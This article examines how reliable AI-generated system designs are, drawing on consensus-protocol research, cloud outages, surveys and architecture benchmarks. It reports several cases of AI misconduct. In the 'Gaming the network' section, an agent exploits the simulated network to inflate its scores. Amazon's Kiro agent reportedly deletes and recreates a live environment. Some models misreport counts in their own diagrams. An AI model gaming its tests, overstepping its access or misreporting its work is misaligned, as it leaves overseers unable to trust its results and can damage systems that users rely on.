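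Candidates from rounds 3 to 14 lost availability even though a majority of the machines survived. The defects were in the code that registers clients, transfers data during recovery and manages connections between machines. Latency figures alone would not have revealed them. The agent's instructions required the protocol to tolerate crashes, but their rule for keeping a new version was based only on speed, so a fast protocol that stopped working after a crash could satisfy it. The version had to improve mean latency or p99 by at least 1% and worsen the other by no more than 0.2%.

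The EPFL group also tried SkySynth, which came from the Berkeley researchers behind *Barbarians at the Gate*. After improving single algorithms, the Berkeley researchers moved on to a general search framework, which Liu, Cemri and colleagues describe in *SkyDiscover*. In September 2026 they moved on to SkySynth, whose agents build whole systems and test them as they go. Burgelin and colleagues asked it for 20 rounds, but it spent the whole run building and repairing its first candidate. They stopped it after about 11.5 hours and 486 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Some client requests never completed, so the group couldn't fully measure the protocol's latency.

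Neither trial was a controlled comparison with the group's own system, as the paper says of the Codex run. Codex had no prepared notes on the research literature, and its starting code lacked two protocols that the group's eventual result builds on. The trials show that capable agents can fail in this way, but there are too few of them to estimate how often they do.

### Three additions to a coding agent

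The group's own system, AI-GREEMENT, is a harness, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and test results. It uses the same Codex agent and model, and adds three parts for consensus research.

The first is a knowledge base drawn from 22 papers. Models drafted notes on each protocol's assumptions, messages, recovery and safety argument, and the researchers corrected them against the papers. An index links the notes through 24 concepts, so an agent can see how different protocols solve the same problem. Before changing which machines must vote, for example, the agent can look up what a new leader must still be able to learn after a crash.

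A modular skeleton supplies the code that every protocol needs, such as networking, client handling and benchmarks. The agent writes only the protocol itself, the rules for how clients contact it, and a planner that assigns roles to machines. Any piece the agent hasn't written yet produces an error, so an unfinished candidate can't score well by falling back on a default. The agent also no longer has to rewrite the connection code each time, which addresses the kind of defect that spoiled rounds 3 to 14.

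The third part is a set of definitions and worked proofs for Lean, another proof checker. The researchers defined linearizability, the property that every protocol must have. It requires all the answers that clients receive to fit a single order of commands, in which a command that finished before another began comes first. The agent describes what each machine stores and how it reacts to messages and timeouts, then proves that every possible sequence of events has this property. In *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge*, Hui, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead had a program try every sequence. According to Burgelin and colleagues, that work covered at most four machines.

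AI-GREEMENT starts with the checks that take the least work. The agent compares a design with the notes, builds it if it looks promising, and measures its latency. If the design is fast enough, the harness shuts down machines until it reaches the maximum number of failures the protocol must tolerate. Throughput has to return to 90% of its earlier level and stay there. The agent writes a proof only for the final version. Ten of the 20 rounds ended before the agent had built anything. The winning design combined new rules for completing writes with an idea from a candidate the agent had rejected one round earlier, and it passed all 27 crash tests.

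The whole process took about 24 hours and 778 million tokens, which would cost about $199 at list prices. More than 90% of the tokens went to the Lean description and proof. That price doesn't include the researchers' work on the notes, the skeleton and the worked proofs.

### Fast reads, slower writes

The resulting protocol, A-GREEMENT, combines mechanisms mostly from earlier protocols in a new way. Selected machines hold leases, which are temporary permissions to answer reads without asking the others. To keep those answers correct, the protocol counts a write as complete only when a majority of machines and every machine with a lease on that item have accepted it.

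A-GREEMENT handles data items according to how often clients use them. For the most popular items, it can let a machine close to the readers control when a write completes, so that this machine can keep answering reads with the old value until then. For ordinary items, the machines send their votes straight to the client, which saves a step. Writes to rarely used items bypass the leader and complete in one round trip to a fixed majority, unless two of them collide. A planner makes these assignments in advance from a sample of the traffic and the measured network delays, and a misleading sample makes the system slower but not incorrect.

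The researchers compared A-GREEMENT with four existing protocols on a cluster that simulated the network delays between distant cities. Requests kept arriving at a set rate, as in a real sale. The table gives the mean and p99 latency in milliseconds for A-GREEMENT and its two closest rivals, averaged over six deployments of 5 or 9 machines.

| Share of writes | A-GREEMENT | SwiftPaxos | Bodega |
|---|---|---|---|
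| 50% | 101 mean, 186 p99 | 115 mean, 164 p99 | 145 mean, 263 p99 |
| 5% | 46 mean, 169 p99 | 115 mean, 164 p99 | 69 mean, 242 p99 |
| None | 34 mean, 56 p99 | 115 mean, 164 p99 | 34 mean, 56 p99 |

Mean latency was 12.2% lower than the fastest rival's when half the requests were writes, and 33.3% lower when 5% were. With half writes, reads took 57 milliseconds and writes took 145, while SwiftPaxos took 115 for both. The p99 latency in that workload was 13.8% higher than SwiftPaxos's. An online shop where most visitors only browse would probably benefit, but its orders would probably take longer because they are writes.

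The group left deployments of 13 and 17 machines out of the averages because some of the older protocols became overloaded at those sizes. Including them would have made the new protocol, A-GREEMENT, look better by comparison. In one 17-machine deployment where half the operations were writes, SwiftPaxos averaged 517 milliseconds and A-GREEMENT averaged 229.

In a separate experiment, the researchers crashed the leader of a five-machine system under a load of 20,000 requests a second, then crashed a second machine 15 seconds later. In all nine runs, A-GREEMENT recovered to at least 90% of its earlier throughput within about three seconds of each crash. It did not consistently recover faster than the older protocols.

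These experiments measured running code, so they are stronger evidence than a judgement of a design on paper. But each latency test measured only ten seconds of traffic, and the network was an imitation. Crashed machines were never restarted, because the protocol assumes that machines don't restart, and the survivors kept the accepted commands in memory. The experiments therefore don't show what would happen if a power cut stopped all five machines and they had to restart from their disks.

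### What the Lean proof covers

The Lean proof establishes safety, meaning that the protocol as modelled never gives clients contradictory answers, whatever the order of messages and whichever machines crash, up to the permitted number. It does not establish liveness, meaning that requests eventually get an answer, so even a protocol that never replied would count as safe. The losses of availability in rounds 3 to 14 were failures of liveness, and a safety proof would not have ruled them out. Only the crash tests check A-GREEMENT for this kind of failure, and they cover a limited number of cases.

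The proof also covers a description of the protocol, not the program that ran in the experiments, so a human expert has to check that the two match. Agarwal and colleagues' proofs are stronger here because they cover the code from which Rocq generates the running program. But their agents had an easier task, because the specification was fixed and they did not have to invent a protocol that survives crashes.

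While writing reference proofs with the same tools, the agent found four previously unreported flaws in two designs published by people, EPaxos Revisited and Bodega. Two of the flaws let machines carry out conflicting commands in opposite orders. Another resembles the shop's double charge. When a write to Bodega times out, the client sends it again under a new identifier, so the system can carry it out twice. Suppose one client sets a value to 1 and the reply is late. A second client reads the 1 and changes it to 2. The first client then retries, and the value goes back to 1. A-GREEMENT had borrowed ideas from Bodega and inherited one of its flaws, which the researchers removed before the final measurements.

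### Gaming the network

Burgelin and colleagues also removed an improvement that depended on an unrealistic feature of their simulated network, which gave every message its own random delay. The agent sent each request over two connections to the same machine and used whichever copy arrived first, so every request had two chances of a short delay. On a real network, two messages sent together to the same place usually arrive in order, so the trick would gain little. The researchers had told the agent that they would also use a separate, hidden set of tests. This discouraged shortcuts written for particular test cases, but it could not expose this trick because both sets of tests used the same network model.

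The main weakness of the view that machine checks are enough is that a model searching for whatever passes will also find the gaps in the checks. Two examples are a store that refuses every write and a network that rewards duplicates. More searching makes such results more likely. People closed the gap in both cases. One group used an automatic script, and the other read the code and relied on their knowledge of how real networks behave.

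Burgelin and colleagues conclude that consensus experts are still needed at every stage. Before the search, experts have to decide which failures the protocol must survive, what counts as correct and which workloads matter. During the search, an expert monitoring a long run can stop it if it is making no progress. Afterwards, experts have to check whether the improvements are real and whether the formal description matches the protocol.

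The researchers also found weaknesses that the checks had missed. The agent grouped writes in a way that made some wait for slower ones, although a better grouping would have been safe. After certain failures, the protocol also permanently stops using its fast route for rarely used items, with no benefit. The researchers left both weaknesses in place to keep the protocol they measured close to the agent's design.

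## The view that the engineering process matters more than who wrote the design

People wrote both the consensus protocols in which the EPFL group's agent found flaws and the version of Umbra that returned a wrong answer. Some engineers conclude that it matters little whether a person or a model produced a design. In their view, reliability depends on how a team then tests the system, how carefully it releases changes, and how quickly it can undo a bad one.

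In *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, Majors (2026) argues that the engineering process matters more than who wrote the design. Majors co-founded Honeycomb, which sells tools for observing live software, and so has a commercial interest in the argument. Majors writes that since November 2025, models have produced code about as good as the median engineer's, at least for common patterns. Engineers used to learn how a system worked mainly by writing it, and Majors argues that this stops when code takes almost no effort to produce. But in Majors's view, engineers' understanding of a system always differed from what users experienced, so they should study production, the live system that customers use.

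### What a careful release can catch

In a staged release, a team sends a small share of its traffic to the new version, compares its results with the old version's, and increases the share if nothing looks wrong. If something does, the team rolls back to the old version. Some teams also use feature flags, which are switches that turn off a piece of new code without another release.

Suppose the invented online shop takes 20 orders a second in an ordinary week and sends 5% of them, or one a second, through its new order service. If one payment in a thousand times out after the money has moved, and each retry succeeds, three or four customers an hour pay twice. A team that compares charges with orders would notice within a day, roll back the service and refund those customers.

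The same release would not reveal the flaw in the connection pool. Nobody is competing for a discounted product that week, so queries stay fast and most of the 50 connections stay idle. A staged release finds flaws that show up in a small fraction of ordinary requests but misses those that need a rare combination of conditions.

### Mistakes in systems that people wrote

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly selected, user-reported failures in five established systems that store or process data on many machines, including Cassandra and Redis. The software they studied predates AI coding tools. They counted a failure as catastrophic if most or all users lost service or data.

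According to the researchers' 2015 summary of *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, 92% of the catastrophic failures began with an error that should not have been fatal but that the software handled incorrectly. Many of the mistakes were trivial. Programmers had left the error-handling code empty, or had written a "TODO" comment and never come back to it. A similar mistake in the shop would be to charge the card after detecting that the inventory service had failed to reserve the item.

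Yuan and colleagues could reproduce almost all the failures with three machines or fewer, but they often had to trigger several events in a particular order. They concluded that simple tests of the error-handling code would have prevented most of the catastrophic failures. They also wrote a program that searches code for error-handling mistakes without running it, and developers fixed or confirmed 143 of the problems it found. These results support the process view, because a simple extra check would have helped more than a cleverer designer. But most of the mistakes were in code, not architecture, and a sample of only failures can't show how often such systems fail.

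### Three updaters and an empty address

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 and 20 October 2025 began with a design flaw. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* doesn't mention AI. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on, and programs find it by looking up its network address in DNS, the internet's address directory. One program regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to use. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run independently in separate locations so that a local failure can't stop the updates.

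The failure took four steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan.
3. The slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor cleaned up outdated plans and deleted the old one, which was by then in use.

DynamoDB's main address in the region was now empty, and the automation could not repair it. Each step made sense by itself, and AWS had added the extra copies to improve availability. An ordinary test would reveal the flaw only if one Enactor happened to stall at the right moment, though a tester could cause the delay on purpose.

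Engineers restored the address in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, had lost track of many of its physical servers and had to register them again. There were so many servers to register that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. This is the same kind of self-sustaining overload that kept the shop's database busy with useless work. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted machines to empty the queues. AWS later said it was building tests for this recovery.

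### The update that passed its tests

Microsoft's outage of November 2026 is harder to explain under the process view, because Microsoft had tested the change that caused it and released it in stages. In July the company updated the gateway servers that connect users to Microsoft 365, its email and office software. Microsoft first tries such changes in laboratories and on small parts of its network, a practice that *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes as standard for large online services. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

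The update contained a defect that caused lock contention, in which parts of a program wait for something that only one of them can use at a time. Under certain loads, the contention used up a server's processor and memory. Microsoft had focused its load tests on weaker machines to find out whether an update would overwhelm them, but this defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores.

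According to Microsoft's final report (2026), North American use was at its peak on 12 November while planned maintenance had reduced capacity and traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the email gateways. Microsoft adds that this combination would have been within normal limits without the defect. When a server stopped responding, automatic systems sent its traffic to a healthy one, which then failed in the same way. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

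The Straits Times reports that rolling back recent updates had no effect because the defect was months old. Feature flags could not switch it off quickly either. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. Meanwhile, traffic that had been waiting overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back. Based on the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the disruption lasted almost 24 hours. Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage* quotes Microsoft as saying the incident was "not related to cyber or AI / agents".

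A supporter of the process view can reply that the process was incomplete, since load tests on newer machines might have exposed the defect. That may be right, but supporters could say something similar after any outage. The view is testable only if they specify in advance which tests and safeguards are enough.

### What happened at Amazon

The best-documented outages linked to AI are Amazon's, though the company disputes much of the account. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in mid-December 2025. According to the technology news site GeekWire's summary of the story, engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent Kiro to make changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Several employees described a second incident, which The Decoder reports involved another Amazon coding tool,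 Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a reply attributing the December interruption to user error. Someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), and Amazon argued that the same could happen with any developer tool or with a manual change. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. AWS told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in the company. In its reply, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything. It made peer review mandatory for access to production.

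In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app went down for nearly six hours, which Amazon blamed on an erroneous "software code deployment". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this was one of four serious incidents in a week. Amazon then called engineers to a meeting on 10 March. A briefing note seen by the Financial Times, and quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes.

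Amazon replied again, describing the meeting as a routine weekly review and the outages, which fell within a single week, as separate and unrelated. It said that none involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed that outage on its own systems, which had let one team's error spread further than it should have. It denied that AWS was involved and that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

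The two sides may conflict partly because they are describing different things. The briefing note covered several months, while Amazon counted incidents from one week. An engineer who acts on a model's advice has made an AI-assisted change even if the model wrote no code. The accounts of the sign-off rule do contradict each other, and outsiders can't tell which is correct. Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company provided no data that others could use to check this.

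### Flawed design, bad deployment or too much access

An outage counts against a design only if the design caused it. A flawed design can fail even when everyone installs and runs it correctly. But an outage can also happen because a team deploys a faulty version or the wrong settings, or because an agent with too much access destroys a system that was working well.

| Outage | Reported cause | Kind of fault | Reported role of AI |
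|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB, October 2025 | An out-of-date check let an old plan replace a new one | Flawed design | None |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | A role had too many permissions | Too much access | Kiro deleted the environment, according to the Financial Times; Amazon blames user error |
| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | An erroneous code deployment | Bad deployment, with few details | Disputed; Amazon says no AI-written code was involved |
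| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Lock contention, which automatic rerouting then spread | Defective code and a design that spread the failure | None, according to Microsoft |

Nobody has reported that a model chose the architecture in any of these cases. The two outages with the clearest technical explanations are also the two that nobody has blamed on AI. The Amazon incidents are evidence about how companies supervise AI tools, but they provide almost no evidence about the quality of generated designs.

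The Kiro incident gives the process view some support, since tighter permissions would have stopped a person as well as an agent. But even if any tool could have caused the interruption, as Amazon says, some may be more likely to than others. An engineer with the same permissions might never consider deleting a live environment to fix a problem.

### Surveys of AI use and stability

*DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), from Google's DORA research programme, is the largest survey on this question, with answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals. It describes AI as an "amplifier" that increases the strengths of well-run organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones, which is close to the process view.

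The survey also found that people who used AI more reported more instability in software delivery, meaning that changes to live software more often went wrong and needed fixing. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, quotes DORA's estimate that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report greater personal effectiveness and better organisational performance, but also more instability. This fits less well with the view that process matters most, because if process alone determined reliability, AI use should make no difference once the processes are the same.

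This is a statistical association between self-reports, so something the researchers did not measure could explain it. It may also be out of date, because the survey ran from 13 June to 21 July 2025 (Google, 2025), before the improvement in models that Majors describes. The association between AI use and delivery speed had already reversed, from slower software delivery in DORA's 2024 survey to faster delivery in 2025, while the association with instability remained.

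A more recent survey, conducted by the research firm Coleman Parkes in July and August 2026, had more alarming results. It covered 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases. Undo, which sells debugging tools, commissioned the survey, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of the leaders knew of an incident or outage in live software "linked to" their organisation's use of AI coding tools in the previous six months.

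Under this wording, a company that had trouble with one of 10,000 AI-assisted changes would answer yes, and so would a company where half the changes failed. "Linked to" can mean anything from a design that collapsed under load to bad advice from a chatbot. The leaders did not give a matching figure for incidents linked to code that people wrote, and large companies had plenty of those before AI. Undo also benefits if companies worry about bugs. The result is decent evidence that many large firms have had AI-linked incidents, but it does little to show that AI made outages more frequent.

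Two other figures from the survey are reasons to think authorship might still matter. The leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their engineers fully understand it, and 93% said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's root cause. If engineers take twice as long to repair code they don't understand, that code causes twice as much downtime even if it fails no more often than other code.

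The number of changes matters too. Suppose a team releases 100 changes a month, 5% of them are faulty, and its process catches 90% of the faulty ones. One faulty change gets through every two months. If agents let the team release 300 changes a month of the same quality, three get through every two months. To bring that back down to one, the process would have to catch about 97% of the faulty changes. So a process that was good enough for people's work may not be good enough for a model's, even if the model makes no more mistakes per change.

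### Why nobody knows the failure rate

To calculate how often generated designs fail, researchers would need to know how many are in use, how long each has run and under what load, and how many failures came from the design itself. They would also need the same figures for comparable designs by people, and no source on these outages has either set.

Companies' outage reports rarely mention systems that kept working, and they don't routinely record whether a model proposed the architecture. Many systems now mix decisions by people and models. Yuan and colleagues' 92% figure is about the causes of the catastrophic failures in their sample, and it could be the same whether one system in ten failed or one in ten thousand. DORA's data cover how people work, and Undo's cover whether a company had at least one incident.

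Publicity distorts the record as well. An outage at a company that sells coding agents makes news partly because of the agent, and the company has a commercial reason to blame something else. It is also getting harder to compare teams that use AI with teams that don't, because few teams work without it. TechTarget reports that 90% of developers in DORA's 2025 survey used AI, up from 76% the year before.

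### Where the three views disagree

The production record can't settle which of the three views is right, but it helps narrow the disagreement to four questions that researchers can study more directly.

People disagree about whether generated designs will meet their requirements when measured. Supporters of the assistant view expect many to fall short, as ChatGPT's choice of service mesh did in the hotel test. Those who rely on machine checks expect an agent to fix the shortfalls if it can run experiments. Supporters of the process view expect designs by people and models to do about equally well after the same tests. Researchers can check these predictions by running the designs under load and crashing parts of them.

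**When a design fails, was the model unable to do better, or had nobody stated the requirement?** If the shop's owner never mentioned lost replies, a double charge may reflect an incomplete request. If the owner did state that each customer must pay only once, and the model still wrote a design that charged some twice, the fault lies with the model. Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving a model the same task with and without the requirement. Better instructions would fix only the failures caused by incomplete requests. The assistant view depends on people to know what is missing from a request, whereas machine checks can enforce only what someone has written down.

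An architect who approves a model's proposal has to be able to recognise a bad one, and Amazon's mandatory peer review relies on the same ability. The DynamoDB fault shows how difficult this can be, since each step was reasonable and the steps were dangerous only when events happened in an unlikely order. If reviewers often miss such flaws in designs that read well, a person's approval makes someone accountable but does little to prevent failures.

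**Is passing the checks enough when a failure could be serious?** Microsoft's update had passed its load tests and run for months. The process view is most convincing where a team can notice a problem early and undo it, as the shop can by refunding a few double charges. It is much weaker for a system that controls a medical device, because a rollback can't reverse an injury. A proof can rule out some failures before anyone uses the system, but only those its specification covers. Safety standards therefore call for more evidence than a list of passed tests.

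## How generated designs score when judged on paper

Many researchers evaluate generated designs without building them. They ask a model for a diagram or written description and score that, which is much quicker than building dozens of systems and testing them under load.

Researchers judge a generated design on paper in three main ways. They can compare it with a reference design, usually made by people, and count the matching parts and connections. They can also ask experts to rate it, or have another language model rate it, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. All three methods can show whether a design has the expected parts, but none requires running the system, putting it under load or crashing it.

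*Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026) cites a 2025 literature review which found that research on AI and architecture had largely neglected to evaluate quality attributes, and that many studies had no baseline for comparison.

### A perfect match on one machine

Suppose a researcher has a reference diagram of the invented online shop. It has five boxes, for the gateway, the order, inventory and payment services, and the database. Five arrows show which part calls which. The researcher asks a model for a design and scores the boxes and arrows separately with a measure called F1:

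F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the generated elements that also appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's elements that the model generated. If the reference has five boxes and five arrows, a model that draws only those same boxes and arrows gets a perfect 1.0 for both.

The diagram doesn't show how many copies of each part run or where they run. The model may have put one copy of everything on a single machine. That machine would be a single point of failure, meaning that the whole shop goes offline if it stops. A design with three copies of each service on separate machines could have the same diagram.

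Suppose a second model adds a standby database, with an arrow showing that the main database keeps it up to date. Its design has six boxes and six arrows, and five of each match. Precision is 5/6 and recall is 1, so F1 falls to 0.91 even though this design is safer.

A more detailed reference could include the standby database, but designs that achieve the same availability in another way would then score lower. The quality of the reference limits any score of this kind. Sahu and colleagues, for example, found that a model listed correct product properties that their expert had left out.

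### The right boxes and the wrong arrows

*Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2ABench, the largest comparison of this type. It covers 68 software projects, 17 from graduate courses and 51 from GitHub. For each project, a model receives a structured list of requirements and writes an architecture diagram as text, which software then tries to draw. The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder, each with a plain prompt and in three agent frameworks. Of 1,088 attempts, 866 produced a diagram that the software could draw.

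The valid diagrams covered 67% to 85% of the reference components on average, depending on the model and framework. They did much worse on connections, where no combination of model and framework got an F1 above 0.176. Extra connections were the most common structural error, making up 39% of the total.

The researchers checked a sample of 233 missing connections by hand and found that 28% could not be worked out from the requirements, so not all of the omissions were model errors. But even when they counted only connections that followed directly from the requirements, the overall F1 was about 0.11.

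Some of the design choices counted as errors might be improvements. In an earlier version of the benchmark, with 17 projects, GPT-5 added a central log collector to a music application and connected it to 12 other parts. The researchers counted this as over-design because the requirements didn't mention it, but they noted that such collectors are standard in large microservice systems, where engineers use logs to find out why something failed.

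Li and colleagues then had a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, rate each diagram from 1 to 5 on completeness, faithfulness to the requirements, architectural soundness, traceability and readability. On the structural scores, Qwen3-Coder in the OpenHands framework came closest to the reference connections, but GPT-5 with a plain prompt got higher ratings on everything except readability.

Three people with about four years of development experience rated 272 of the diagrams to check the model's scores. About 73% of the model's scores were within one point of theirs. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, because a judge that always answered 3 would meet it whenever people gave a 2, 3 or 4.

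R2ABench has no separate score for scalability, availability or failure handling. It covers them indirectly, because the judging model checks whether a diagram addresses the requirements that matter most to the architecture. The diagrams covered 49% of these requirements in the course projects and 58% in the GitHub projects, compared with 67% and 70% of requirements overall.

One of the paper's examples closely resembles the online shop. The system sends payments to an outside company, and the requirements include reliable payment calls. The researchers say a good diagram should show a concrete mechanism for this, such as a timeout and a retry. A diagram without either deserves a low score, but a model could meet this standard by writing "retry" next to an arrow. That label wouldn't show how many layers retry or where the payment token is created, so a design that charges customers twice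 could also meet the standard.

### Similar words, opposite results

*ArchBench* (Adnan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) brings together five architecture tasks from earlier research on one platform. In one task, a model reads about a design problem and writes a decision with its reasons. The dataset has 1,000 documents from open-source projects, and the platform scores each answer by how closely its text resembles the original.

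One of the measures, ROUGE, counts shared words and phrases, which can make it badly misleading for failure handling. "Retry each failed payment with the same token" and "retry each failed payment with a new token" share six of their eight words, but the first rule prevents a double charge and the second can cause one. ArchBench also uses a measure that compares meanings, which may handle such cases better, though it too rewards general resemblance.

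In two other tasks, models write small cloud functions or whole microservices, and researchers run each project's existing tests on the code. These tests go beyond judging on paper, but the datasets contain only 10 functions and 12 microservices. In one of the remaining two tasks, models match documentation to code files, and in the other they write services for connected devices.

Adnan and colleagues acknowledge that text measures may not fully capture architectural quality and that the tests check whether code works correctly, not whether it is well designed. None of the five tasks is scored on behaviour under load, availability or crash recovery. The paper describes the platform, while the models' results appear on a public leaderboard, so the paper is not evidence that models design well or badly.

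### Experts who preferred the model's design

*From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures* (Albuquerque, Renan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results. The researchers tested OpenAI's o3 in May and June 2025 on two small systems, an online bookshop and a veterinary clinic. The model received a list of what each system should do and proposed services and the links between them. It designed each system once without an example design and once after seeing one for a different system. The researchers compared the results with existing open-source versions of the two systems.

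| Prompt | Services found | Extra services | F1 for services | Links found | Extra links | F1 for links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 11 of 14 | 3 | 0.79 | 32 of 38 | 34 | 0.61 |
| One example | 14 of 14 | 1 | 0.97 | 36 of 38 | 14 | 0.82 |

As in R2ABench, the model was better at choosing parts than at connecting them. The scores were much higher than in R2ABench, but the two systems were small and had clear requirements, and the researchers had tidied the wording first.

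Six experts, each with at least five years' experience designing distributed systems, rated the designs from 1 to 5 without knowing which ones came from a model. The designs that o3 made after seeing an example scored highest in nearly every category. For the bookshop, these averaged 4.75 for correctness and 4.5 for completeness. Even the designs o3 made without an example generally beat the existing systems on completeness, although they got only 2.0 for plausibility. One expert complained that o3 was "connecting everything with everything".

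Experts who didn't know the source preferred a model's design to one that people had built and published. This is evidence that models can cover a system's functions well, and it counts against the idea that generated designs usually look poor to an experienced reader. However, the existing systems were not very strong competition. Experts criticised the clinic's design, for example, because it had no service to manage the pets.

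The ratings provide little evidence of reliability. The requirements listed only functions, with no expected load or uptime, so neither o3 nor the experts had a reliability target to work from. Completeness meant covering those functions. The criterion closest to reliability was plausibility, which the researchers defined as whether a design could realistically be built and operated. They did not ask for separate scores for scalability, availability or failure handling, though some experts commented that the designs made without an example would be hard to scale.

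The numbers also need some caution because each design came from a single run. Six whole-number ratings cannot average 4.75, so some ratings are probably missing or the averages are rounded. Albuquerque and colleagues describe F1 as agreement with one particular implementation, and accept that an extra service or link may be a reasonable alternative.

Extra links between services could reduce availability considerably. When given no example, o3 drew 48 links for the clinic, while the existing system had 26. If a service has to wait for an answer over each link, many of the extra links become hard dependencies, and the clinic's software stops working more often. The links may do little harm if services send messages and carry on without waiting. The comparison records the direction of each link but not whether the caller waits.

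### Counting services

Several of the same researchers also described the structure of generated designs, without judging whether the designs were good, in *Towards a Characterization of Microservice Architectures Generated by Large Language Models* (Pereira, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026). They gave models from OpenAI and DeepSeek descriptions of two existing applications, MediaStore and TeaStore, and asked the models to divide each application into microservices. They ran each combination of model, prompt and application once.

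Without an example in the prompt, the models proposed 7.5 services on average and drew just over half of all possible links between them. With one, they proposed 11 to 11.5 services and drew only 12% to 13% of the possible links. Some of these services had no links, perhaps because they were simple utilities or because the model had divided the system too finely. The two companies' models gave similar results, so adding an example changed the designs more than switching companies did, and a score from a single prompt depends partly on that prompt.

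Pereira and colleagues state that their measures do not directly assess scalability or maintainability, and they did not score availability or failure handling either. Their caution is justified, because if the shop were split into more services, those services would still have to wait for access to the same stock figure.

### When a model gives the marks

A language model can rate hundreds of designs at low cost, but it may accept a claim that nobody has tested. In *Collaborative LLM Agents for C4 Software Architecture Design Automation* (Szczepanik and Chudziak, 2025), four older models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini, designed five systems. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as a "Principal Architect" and rated each design from 1 to 5 for clarity and feasibility. The researchers describe these ratings as rough indicators that may be biased or mistaken, and did not compare them with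 ratings from human experts.

One of the systems was for a library. Its requirements included 99% of searches finishing in under 800 milliseconds, at least 99.5% uptime and room for a million catalogue items. Grok 3 mini's design used React, a tool for building web pages. One reason its report gave for this choice was that React would make 99% of responses arrive in under 800 milliseconds.

Nobody built the system to test the design. React mostly affects what happens in the reader's browser and can't make an overloaded database respond faster. Uptime has to be calculated. If the system depends on seven parts that are each up 99.9% of the time, its overall uptime would be only about 99.3%, which is below the target. The researchers' scoring method had no separate score for speed, scalability or availability, so a design could get a good feasibility rating without any such calculation.

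*Quality-Driven Agentic Reasoning for LLM-Assisted Software Design* (2026) does score scalability. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the generated code and documents against a checklist, without being told which method produced them. The checklist makes the scoring easier for other researchers to repeat, but it measures evidence of good practice, not how much load the system can take. The shop's separate services and connection pool might both earn credit, even though the pool runs out of connections when the database slows down.

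### What experts can see in a diagram

Some reliability problems are visible in a design on paper. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models Applying Software Architectural Patterns*, Hadjichristofi, Tsilimigkounakis and colleagues (2026) asked models to design MyCharts, a web service for making charts, as a set of microservices. Four of the researchers rated each diagram from 0 to 5 on seven criteria, including whether each service managed its own data, whether the design had a way to keep data consistent between services, and whether it met the non-functional (quality) requirements.

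Only the larger models consistently gave each service its own data. Smaller models often used central data storage, which readers can see in a diagram. Sharing a database can limit scalability. The data consistency rating also covers part of failure handling, because a crash between two services' updates can leave their records inconsistent.

This is the closest any of these diagram ratings comes to measuring reliability, but it is still indirect. The researchers did not score availability separately, and they point out that their diagrams don't show how a system behaves while running or which machines it runs on. For example, a diagram can show that a design uses transactions without showing what happens to a card payment that the transactions don't cover.

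Hadjichristofi and colleagues also asked the models for simple facts about their own diagrams, such as how many services called each service and what share of services had their own data store. The researchers checked the answers against their own counts and found that nearly all the models were right less than half the time. Some seemed to have copied typical values from general documentation. A model's summary of its own design is therefore weak evidence, even for things a reader can count.

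### The same omission every time

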